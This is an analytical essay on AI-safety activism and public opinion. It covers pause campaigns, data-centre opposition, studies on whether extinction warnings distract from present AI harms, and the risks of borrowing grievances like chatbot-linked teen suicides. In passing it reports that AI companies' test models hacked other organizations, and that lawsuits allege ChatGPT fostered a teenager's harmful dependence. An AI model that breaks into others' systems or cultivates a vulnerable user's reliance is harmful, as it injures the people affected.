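The figures don't fit this explanation very well. Reform's largest gain, 21 points, was in Scotland, where 51 per cent completely distrusted the government on AI. Complete distrust was higher in the East Midlands (64 per cent), but Reform gained only 11 points there, the same as the Greens. Only 3 per cent of the group the researchers call "Alarmed Populists" trusted the government to control AI, yet slightly more of the group favoured the Greens (28 per cent) than Reform (25 per cent).

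AI is also unlikely to be driving many of these decisions. Few people named it among the issues that mattered most to them, and it ranked far behind the cost of living, immigration and health care. The survey also measured worry more than anger.

The focus groups did reveal anger about algorithms that charge people different prices. In response, one youth worker recommended searching for holidays in a browser's private mode. That is something each customer does alone, and if it works, it helps only that customer and leaves the pricing system unchanged.

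Distrust of the government doesn't seem to stop people from taking part in politics. In the past year, 57 per cent of the distrustful Alarmed Populists had signed a petition and about a quarter had contacted their member of parliament, while 45 per cent of the most optimistic group had done nothing political. The petitions may have been about any issue.

A specific remedy also seemed to help. In a dial test, ratings rose by 11 to 18 points in every group when one message proposed an independent regulator with legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. A message about long-term risks, which called more generally for human control and safeguards, had the lowest rating when it ended. It did better once people had time to think, so the low rating doesn't mean they rejected it.

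### A planning meeting and a treaty

Objectors to a data centre know when officials will vote on it, and they win if the officials refuse permission. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports refusals in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Edinburgh, where councillors rejected their own planners' advice to approve the project.

Nobody seems to have a reliable worldwide count of local victories against data centres. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, estimated in 2025 that opponents had blocked American projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. Reports often combine these as $64 billion "blocked or delayed", which overstates the victories because developers can still build the delayed data centres. They can also build refused ones elsewhere. These figures don't show whether this anger helps campaigners against catastrophe.

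A global halt has no date or single decision-maker. Suppose it requires the American and Chinese governments to agree, and inspectors to be able to verify the agreement. If each government has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, verification has a 50 per cent chance of being possible, and these chances are independent, the halt has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2 per cent chance. But the governments' decisions probably aren't independent. If China became 80 per cent likely to agree once America had, the chance would rise to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 per cent. Campaigners can therefore make a halt look less hopeless by asking each side to promise to stop if the other does.

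The organizers of the London march on 28 February 2026 took a similar approach. According to PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, they demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a pause "in principle". This meant that the company would pause if all the others did and independent auditors verified it. An executive could meet this demand in one sentence. PauseAI UK told supporters that it shouldn't take long "to get the next win".

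The demand is easier to win because it requires so little of a company that an executive could agree to it and change nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI's endorsement of "Pacing the Frontier" looks like a step in the same direction, but there is no evidence that the march influenced it.

PauseAI (2026) reported "more than 300" marchers, and *One year of PauseAI UK* later said "around 300". A volunteer who took part wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) that there were thousands. Organizers rarely underestimate their own marches, so about 300 is much more likely. The organizers called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI.

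The marchers included people worried about safety, jobs, art and democracy. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, one speaker said they had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down". The coalition went further and asked the government for a global pause on frontier research and binding citizens' assemblies on AI, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). The assemblies would give ordinary people a say, and Britain could set them up without waiting for China.

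### What else can people do?

| Action | Who decides, and when | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|
| Object to a data centre | Local officials, at a scheduled vote | Several refusals |
| Strike over a contract | The employer, during negotiations | New York nurses won AI safeguards |
| Contact a legislator about a bill | Legislators, when they vote | Meetings, but no clear change in the law |
| Boycott a chatbot | Each customer, at any time | Publicity, but no known effect on development |
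| Demand a global halt | Several governments, at no fixed time | None yet |

Contacting a legislator works best when there is a specific text to change. After a PauseAI event, several participants met their members of the European Parliament, partly to push for extending the law to AI systems that companies use internally before releasing them. A bill also gives campaigners a date to work toward, but it can fail, as a proposed AI bill of rights in Florida did despite attracting support.

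Anyone can join a boycott today. The QuitGPT campaign asks people to stop using ChatGPT because of its maker's political links to Donald Trump. That gives supporters a clear opponent but is likely to put off Trump's voters. And a customer who moves to a rival chatbot pays another company to develop AI.

Workers have probably had the clearest successes. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that 15,000 nurses went on strike in New York in early 2026, with AI as one of the issues, and won safeguards in their contracts for the first time. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Both groups had employers who needed their labour and could grant what they wanted. None of these workers was trying to prevent extinction, but AI researchers who want to prevent it could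 use the same kind of pressure.

Campaigners should be careful about which victories they claim. In Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab's *Where is the AI safety movement?* says that activists used the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams to force cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020.

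Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. He told Transformer that abolition was extremely costly, "and yet they did it anyway". The committee that abolitionists founded in 1787 attacked the slave trade rather than slavery itself, and Parliament could ban the trade with a single law. Many supporters also gave up sugar grown by slaves. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Someone who expects dangerous AI within five years can copy the narrow demand but can't wait twenty years for it to succeed.

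## Do warnings of catastrophe take attention from present AI harms?

Some people who study or oppose present AI harms, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers, argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people who suffer those harms. These critics might otherwise be allies of campaigners against AI catastrophe. Some campaigns now combine the two concerns, but in 2023 the two camps were mostly arguing with each other.

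### The charge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Within days Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied through the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking AI-generated media. But they wrote that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and complained that the letter ignored stolen data, exploited workers and the concentration of power.

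Their reply is a better injustice frame than the letter it answered. They pointed to victims, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatized by filtering AI outputs. They blamed the companies and demanded laws requiring them to disclose how they build their systems. They also objected that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine.

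*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a *Nature* editorial published that June, gave two reasons for its title. One was that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop AI and investors to spend on it, which weakens the case for regulation. The other was that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Both claims could be true even if the public worried about present harms as much as ever.

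In October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, made the more specific claim that putting hypothetical harms ahead of existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, collected this and similar statements and complained that hardly anyone on either side had looked for evidence.

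Attention is limited, as critics of these warnings usually argue, but a story about extinction might replace one about football rather than one about biased software. It might also make an editor curious about other problems with AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly doubts that talk of extinction created the investment boom, since the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the talk and the boom. Whether warnings of catastrophe take attention from present harms is therefore a factual question, and the answer could differ for public concern, news coverage, funding and legislators' time.

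### Five headlines and public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public concern. It reports three preregistered online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain.

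Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with short lead texts. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms, and a third about benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

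The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the charge were right, they should also have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
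| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

Only the −0.42 result supports the charge. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they tested, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment's published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than 0.2 is unlikely. The earlier fall might still have been real for some people. The third experiment had no British participants, and it asked everyone to rate every outcome, whereas earlier participants had rated only one outcome of each kind.

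In the third experiment, participants also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever headlines they had seen.

But reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following the news for years. Participants could also raise their score for extinction without lowering any other, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals, which leaves open the question of how institutions set their agendas and allocate funding.

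Grunewald studied people's behavior outside an experiment, mainly through Google search data. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to the camp that worries about extinction, so he had some stake in the answer. After extinction risk became news in spring 2023, searches rose for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and most of the well-known critics he checked. Several critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before, perhaps because journalists reporting a warning wanted someone to dispute it.

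Grunewald then tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI generally. Most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. He names copyright as a possible exception, because interest in extinction seemed to reduce searches for it. His table also shows a smaller reduction for "AI ethics", which he doesn't mention. He admits that the statistical model leaves out other likely causes, so none of these estimates deserves much weight.

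The evidence does not support the claim that warnings of catastrophe make the public less worried about present AI harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this directly over the short term and found no consistent sign of it.

### Other things to worry about

Existing worries may instead take attention from warnings of catastrophe. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common reason among the 342 who disagreed was that other priorities mattered more. This reason was given by 36 per cent of them, or about 11 per cent of all respondents. The younger half of those who disagreed gave it more often than the older half (43 per cent against 28).

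The competing concerns people named were mainly climate change, war and pandemics rather than other harms from AI, so this isn't quite the reverse of the charge that warnings of catastrophe take attention from present AI harms. The statement had compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to the comparison, though some of them might still have supported action on AI. The sample also wasn't weighted to match the population, and people don't always know why they hold an opinion.

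The result is also early. More than a fifth of those who disagreed said AI was not a threat yet, and one complained that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. Fewer people might say so after the break-ins of 2026, but nobody seems to have asked the question again. The closest later evidence is from 2025, when Trippenbach and colleagues observed that AI ranks low among the problems people consider important. This fits the idea that other worries come first, but it doesn't show why anyone rejects a warning.

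### What newspapers printed

A topic can take a larger share of the news without reducing coverage of other topics. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, five of them about extinction. A year later they publish 300, 45 of them about extinction. Extinction's share has risen from 5 to 15 per cent, but the number of articles about other dangers has also risen, from 95 to 255.

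Coverage of AI's dangers did grow after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles using language associated with danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. That figure combines every kind of danger. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, separated them, using 16,312 English-language articles on AI's negative effects published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024:

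| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Extinction did not dominate these articles, though it received nearly four times as much coverage as environmental damage, the harm that best moved people to act in the British trial. The shares are approximate because the researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and used an AI model to sort them. In a sample they checked by hand, the model had put about 15 per cent of the harms into a plainly wrong category. They also pooled almost three years of coverage, so the results would not show whether extinction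 had displaced all other harms for a few weeks in 2023.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) tracked changes over time in opinion articles from leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. The researchers read all 74 articles that were really about AI and classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term risks and 32 as neither. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risks. After ChatGPT's release, articles on short-term risks increased more than articles on long-term risks. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written an opinion article whose Swedish title means roughly "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so she left colleagues to code that article.

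None of these studies supports the charge that warnings of catastrophe take news coverage away from present harms. But they count articles without measuring how prominent each one was, and they can't show how much coverage present harms would have received if nobody had warned of extinction.

### Who got the grants

There is less evidence on money. Grunewald listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of work on present harms. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, months after warnings of extinction had become news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over what period.

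The trend in DAIR's grants is less clear. Ford raised its support from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. But MacArthur gave DAIR a two-year grant of $1 million in 2021, and the list shows no later MacArthur grant. If the list is complete, DAIR's yearly income from the two foundations would have fallen once Ford's earlier grant ran out. MacArthur could have had many reasons for not making another grant.

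Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so a list that ends in 2023 could show only a very fast diversion of money. It also can't show what the foundations would have given without the warnings. The charge that warnings divert money is most plausible for donors who might fund either cause, and least plausible for those who care only about extinction and would never have funded research on bias. Nobody seems to have followed individual donors to find out how many of each there are, so the charge is essentially untested.

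### What legislators worked on

The clearest case of extinction taking up officials' time is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. By Grunewald's count, three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. He accepts this as some evidence that warnings of catastrophe take attention from present harms. The organizers had said beforehand that existing international and national processes could better deal with harms such as bias. This was a reasonable division of labour if those processes were in fact used to address such harms, but it left most present harms off the main agenda.

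President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. A Senate subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, including one on journalism and one on election deepfakes. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. That supports Nature's complaint about who dominates the debate, but industry witnesses can dominate a hearing on any subject, including present harms.

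American states have worked mostly on present harms. In Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), bills on the most advanced or general-purpose models made up 2.9 per cent of that year's state AI bills and bills on "AI safety" another 5.4 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for employment alone. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, 14 of which became law. Only Illinois passed a full safety bill for the most advanced models in that period, becoming the third state to do so, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Bill counts are a crude measure of legislators' time, since one contested bill on advanced models can take more of it than a dozen chatbot bills.

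Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, a present harm, and Colorado has greatly narrowed the law it passed in 2024. Federal pressure is a more obvious explanation than warnings of catastrophe. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", but exempted child safety and data centres, and states have since been busy with both. Enthusiasm for AI may also leave less time to discuss its harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that state committees discussed AI's risks in far less depth than its benefits.

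So the charge has some support at one international summit and none in the American states. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports a change in Congress's agenda this summer, too recent for any of these studies to cover, so the charge is untested for that period. On 10 August, a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked the Speaker of the House to hold hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's test models had hacked other organizations. Anyone measuring how Congress divides its time will have to decide whether such a hearing is about a present harm or a future catastrophe.

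## Does borrowing grievances from present AI harms strengthen or distort the message?

Warnings of AI catastrophe lack a victim and a culprit, and borrowing a present grievance can supply both. This doesn't necessarily make catastrophe less likely, because a company can often satisfy a grieving parent, an author or an angry neighbour and keep building more powerful AI. Whether an alliance with these people reduces the risk depends mostly on what the allies demand.

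### What the parents allege

The strongest grievance available to campaigners is probably the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam.

The Raines allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in a way that made a vulnerable boy depend on it, and that the company squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week to launch the model he used before a Google event. If the second allegation is true, Adam Raine's death and the danger of catastrophe share a cause. A company that rushes its tests to beat a rival could overlook both how its model talks to a suicidal child and the model's ability to break into other computers. The first allegation has much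 less to do with catastrophe, since OpenAI could make ChatGPT colder without making it less capable.

OpenAI denied causing Adam Raine's death and blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by Garcia and several other families, so her case never reached a verdict on liability.

The companies changed their products fairly quickly. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and two months later Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. These changes may protect children, but they don't limit what either company builds next.

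### Laws that could serve two purposes

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms like these and direct public anger towards broader laws. They compare AI to the environment, which people came to see as one political subject after worrying separately about dirty air, wildlife and energy supplies. They list four measures that legislators might adopt in response to suicides linked to chatbots and that could also help prevent a catastrophe: safety tests before release, independent audits, liability, and transparency rules that protect whistleblowers.

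The overlap is real but smaller than the list suggests. Suppose a law makes companies let outside testers check how each new model responds to a distressed teenager. The testers would need early access to the model, expert staff and the power to delay its release, and they would need the same things to check whether it could help someone design a disease. But a model could pass every test about teenagers and still help someone design a disease, so somebody would have to add tests for that. Incident reporting has the same limitation, because a form for reporting suicides won't capture a break-in unless the law also requires reports of break-ins.

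Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their strategy could get no further than age limits or parental controls, which might calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to control AI. They also worry that opponents would dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

A campaigner could still prefer this strategy. Suppose a campaign about extinction has a 2 per cent chance of winning a law that restrains dangerous AI. A campaign about children has a 30 per cent chance of winning some law, and one in ten of those laws would also restrain dangerous AI. Its chance of producing a useful law is

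0.30 × 0.10 = 3%

The campaign about children is then the better choice. If only one law in 20 were useful, the chance would fall to 1.5 per cent, and the campaign about extinction would be better. These numbers are invented, but they show that a borrowed grievance can be much more popular and still be the worse choice.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks a shared goal could hold such a coalition together. She told Transformer that climate activists use very different tactics and often disagree, but they all want to slow and reverse global warming. Hollywood writers on strike over AI, neighbours of a data centre and researchers worried about extinction have no equivalent goal. Rogers suggested that these groups could meet regularly to look for one, though she wasn't sure they would find it.

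PauseAI US admits anyone who accepts its goal. A writer who fears for her income and a researcher who fears extinction can both want a pause. But if a studio offered the writer a good contract, she might lose interest, while the researcher would still want a pause.

### From Molly Russell to the Online Safety Act

A British law seems to support Trippenbach and colleagues' hopes. Molly Russell killed herself in November 2017, six days before her fifteenth birthday, after seeing a great deal of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Bailey writes in *Social war* that her death inspired the government's Online Harms White Paper of April 2019, which proposed a legal duty of care for internet companies and an independent regulator. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. According to Bristows' *The Online Safety Act*, a company that breaks it can be fined £18 million or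 10 per cent of its global turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act covers far more than the material Russell saw. The government's 2021 draft also dealt with terrorism, hate crime, pornography and the sale of drugs and weapons. Much of this breadth was there from the start. According to Leigh Day's *Family of Molly Russell welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019), the White Paper already covered terrorism and child sexual exploitation. Ministers had published an internet safety strategy a month before Russell died, and promised a White Paper in May 2018, before her father began speaking publicly about her death in January 2019. The government was already planning a law, and her story probably made it more urgent and more popular.

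Ministers narrowed one part of the law in 2022, when they dropped a plan to make platforms deal with material that was legal but harmful to adults. They kept the duties to protect children.

Victims do seem to have helped the bill through Parliament. An inquest in 2022 found that online content had contributed to Russell's death "in a more than minimal way". The Independent's *Online safety law must be ‘fit for the memory’* describes Baroness Kidron reading out the names of young victims in the House of Lords while Russell's father watched. A peer who doubted the bill would have found it hard to say so in front of him.

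Since then the government has kept adding rules, mostly to protect children or stop the spread of sexual images. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) lists a social media ban for under-16s and a planned law to stop children's devices from taking or showing nude images. Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026) says the ban should take effect in spring 2027. The law firm observes that privacy, proportionality and free speech now get less attention than they did when Parliament passed the Act.

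The Act has been slow to cover AI. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), from the regulator that enforces it, said that the Act did not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, doesn't search several websites and can't produce pornography. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that the later Act lets ministers make rules about illegal AI-generated content, and makes it a crime to supply chatbots that generate certain prohibited material. But ministers still had to write those rules. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* reported in November 2026 that 81 per cent of British children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the past six months. At that point the government was still only planning to strengthen the rules for chatbots.

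It is also unclear how well the Act protects children. Rebel News' *Ofcom finds no significant change for children* (2026) reports that Ofcom found no significant overall change in the share of children who came across harmful material in the nine months after the child safety duties took effect in July 2025. Rebel News is a partisan outlet, but it quotes the regulator calling the finding "concerning". It also notes that this period ended before Ofcom pressured five large platforms in spring 2026.

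So the Act did grow, but towards more protection for children and more control over images, which were the concerns of the people who campaigned for it. Its rules deal with what companies show people or let them make, and don't limit how capable an AI system may become. People can't expect a child safety law to turn into a law against dangerous AI without a separate campaign.

### Does one family's story hide the cause?

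A story about one victim can also lead readers to misplace blame. Shanto Iyengar called news about a particular person or event "episodic" and news about general conditions "thematic". FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) gives an example of each from coverage of American health care. One newspaper described Reuben Robinson, a 22-year-old from New Jersey who had little medical care until his wife found a public insurance programme they qualified for. Another reported on a plan to repair New Hampshire's health system. Someone who read only the first story might think the Robinsons should have looked for insurance sooner.

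Iyengar's television experiments produced a similar pattern. Viewers of episodic stories about poverty were less likely to blame officials and, as Springer and Harwood (2023) report, more likely to blame the poor.

On this account, someone who hears about Adam Raine might ask why his parents didn't notice what was happening. Or they might blame OpenAI for one bad product without asking why the law let the company decide how long to test a new model.

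The evidence for Iyengar's finding is mixed. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, point out that he used real television reports, so his episodic and thematic versions differed in many ways besides framing. His results also varied considerably across issues.

In a more controlled experiment, 742 white Americans read about immigrants at risk of deportation. Some versions named "the Lina family", while others described the same people as an unnamed group. In some versions the immigrants were light-skinned and ate onion rings at Roy's Diner, and in others they were dark-skinned, ate spicy goat meat and spoke their native language.

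Naming the family made readers blame the immigrants less, which is the opposite of what Iyengar's work would predict. When the story named a family, readers favoured more open immigration policies if the family resembled them, but resemblance made no clear difference when the story named nobody. The effect on policy views is uncertain, because the published statistic (F = 3.41) passes the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. If it is real, a story about one child will help most with people who think he resembles their own child.

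A story about one death is more likely to leave out the decisions behind it than to make people blame the victim. Campaigners for the Online Safety Act eventually had evidence of those decisions. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified that platforms had known about harmful content and even promoted it. Joe Mulhall of the anti-extremism group Hope Not Hate told Bailey that people in his field used to think the companies were failing but trying. After Haugen's testimony, he said, it seemed that "often they knew they were failing, but didn't care". This injustice frame rests on what the companies knew as well as on one girl's death. If the Raines can prove their allegation about hurried tests, it could play the same part in a campaign about AI.

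### The case against a movement

In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht argues that people worried about AI safety shouldn't build a popular movement. He says complicated arguments about losing control of AI have never attracted a mass following, so a movement would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies. He expects those causes to take over the movement because their demands are simpler and more popular.

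He thinks AI safety is especially vulnerable because its experts keep changing their minds about which policies would help. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would already be demanding something unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated demand, but members of a mass movement tend to see doing so as a betrayal.

A movement also needs to know whether it is making progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the count to decide when to move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. Leicht expects that, without such a measure, politicians will offer laws that satisfy a general wish to regulate AI without making anyone much safer.

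Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, made a similar objection. He told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the situation, and gave data centres' water use as an example. A company can answer a fair complaint about water by installing a cooling system that uses less of it, and still train the same model. If the complaint is exaggerated, the company can use the mistake to discredit everyone in the alliance. Rogers replied that many technical and policy experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects.

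Leicht's comparison with Brexit partly undermines his case. He points out that the campaign to leave the European Union united people with very different reasons because it had a single demand, and he says AI safety has no demand as big. But a ban on superintelligence is as big, and tens of thousands of people signed a call for one the month after his essay appeared. A ban also depends less on technical details than a limit on computing power does, although a government would have to define superintelligence before it could enforce one.

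His prediction about weak laws looks stronger. OpenAI introduced parental controls, the kind of response he had in mind, within weeks of the Raines' lawsuit.

Leicht would prefer several narrow groups, each speaking for people it really represents. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Artists could campaign on copyright and unions on work. These groups would still bring victims and anger to the AI debate, but nobody would need to borrow another group's grievances. Encode also co-sponsored a California law on catastrophic risk, so a group known for one issue can sometimes help with another.

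### Six grievances

One way to judge a grievance is to imagine that the companies fix it completely and ask how much of the danger is left.

| Grievance | Remedy people usually demand | Would it restrain the most capable systems? | What remains if companies fix the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to children | Age checks, parental controls, testing, liability | Age checks wouldn't. Testing could, if it covered other dangers | A chatbot that is safe for children, built on an equally powerful model |
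| Job loss | Retraining, compensation, limits on replacing staff | Hardly, unless the limits made advanced AI much less profitable | Workers with an income, and AI that can do their old jobs |
| Data centres | Refusal of permission, less water, fair energy bills | Only if refusals were common enough to cause a shortage of computing power | A quiet, efficient data centre that trains the same models |
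| Copyright | Permission and payment | Barely, because rich companies can pay | Paid authors, and models trained on licensed books |
| Discrimination | Audits, explanations, a right to appeal | Rarely, because most of the systems are much simpler | Fair decisions about jobs and loans |
| Military use | Human control over weapons, refusal of military contracts | In weapons, but not in other uses | The same models in civilian hands |

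A company can settle a real grievance cheaply, as a copyright case against Anthropic shows. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. That same week it announced raising $13 billion from investors. The authors had a strong case and won a very large sum, but the settlement was less than an eighth of what Anthropic had just raised.

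The table suggests three questions to ask before borrowing a grievance.

The first question is whether the present harm and the feared catastrophe have the same cause. If they don't, presenting one as a warning of the other is misleading. Job loss and loss of human control do share a cause, because companies threaten both by trying to build AI that can do whatever people can do. But training a model on pirated books has little to do with whether anyone can control it.

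Campaigners should also ask whether the people responsible for a present harm are also responsible for the risk of catastrophe, since anger at one company doesn't easily transfer to another. OpenAI is a defendant in the Raines' case and also builds some of the most powerful AI. But an employer that uses a biased hiring program may have bought it from a firm that has never trained an advanced model.

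The remaining question is whether one remedy would help with both present AI harms and the risk of catastrophe. This matters most to people trying to prevent a catastrophe, because an alliance can agree on the cause and the culprit and still win a remedy that leaves the danger unchanged. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, reduced children's exposure to fallout, but governments continued testing bombs underground.

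| Grievance | Same cause? | Same culprit? | Same remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to children | Partly (hurried testing) | Often | Testing and liability only |
| Job loss | Yes | Partly, along with employers | Rarely |
| Data centres | Yes (the race for computing power) | Often | Only if refusals are widespread |
| Copyright | Barely | Yes | No |
| Discrimination | Partly (use of unreliable systems) | Rarely | Independent audits, in part |
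| Military use | Partly (giving machines control) | Partly, along with governments | Yes, for weapons |

These answers are rough, and some would change if the demand were different. Parents who ask for an age limit have little in common with campaigners against catastrophe, but parents who ask for independent testing before release have a lot in common with them. Campaigners can therefore find more common ground with their allies by asking them to support a particular remedy, as long as it would help the allies too.

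### The people whose grievance it is

That last condition matters because a coalition that kept only the shared remedies would drop much of what the victims want. A woman rejected by biased hiring software may want compensation, an explanation or the job, and none of these would prevent a catastrophe. If campaigners present her as an early sign that AI is slipping out of control, they also leave out the employer's conduct.

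Some people who work on present harms already object to treating those harms as a smaller version of something else. Joy Buolamwini wrote in 2023 that the term "x-risk" (existential risk) made her think of people AI systems are harming now. The British focus group participant who complained that a message about workers was "written about us" had a similar objection, although that message was about jobs, not extinction.

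They may also suspect that their new allies will leave. Someone who joins a campaign against a data centre only because she fears extinction has no reason to stay once the campaign can no longer slow AI down, even if the neighbours still have no water.

People often campaign for several reasons, and they don't have to list them in order of importance. Suppose Anna belongs to a group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and she speaks at a planning meeting about a data centre. She names the group and says the project would use too much of the town's water, citing the company's own figures. She isn't deceiving anyone, even if water is only her fifth most important concern.

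She would be deceiving people if she called herself an ordinary worried neighbour, repeated an alarming claim about the river without checking it, or claimed to care about the water when she didn't.

The case is harder if everything Anna says about the water is true and sincere, but she doesn't mention her group. Leaving it out may be harmless in a two-minute speech. It becomes deceptive if the neighbours start to rely on her, because her real aim affects which deals she will accept. If the company offers to recycle all its water, the neighbours may want to agree while Anna wants to keep fighting. They should know that before they let her negotiate for them.

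The same rule would apply to an organization, which can begin with harm to children if it believes what it says, supports measures that would help children and doesn't hide its wider aim. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, but few people who see an advertisement will have read their paper. The script Engagious tested was more open because it covered present harms and then catastrophe for the same audience.

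Some people in the AI safety community want this kind of openness. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a coalition against concentrated power in which safety campaigners make clear that their agenda is the well-being of all humanity and other sentient life. Another essay there, *The current AI strategic landscape*, calls for a movement that includes everyone but expresses "zero interest" in pretending to hold other people's politics.

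Openness also has a practical advantage. Leicht argues that politicians treat public anger as a sign of how many other voters feel the same way, and will ignore it if they think an interest group manufactured it. Hidden sponsorship could therefore discredit people who would have been angry without it.

### What alliances have won

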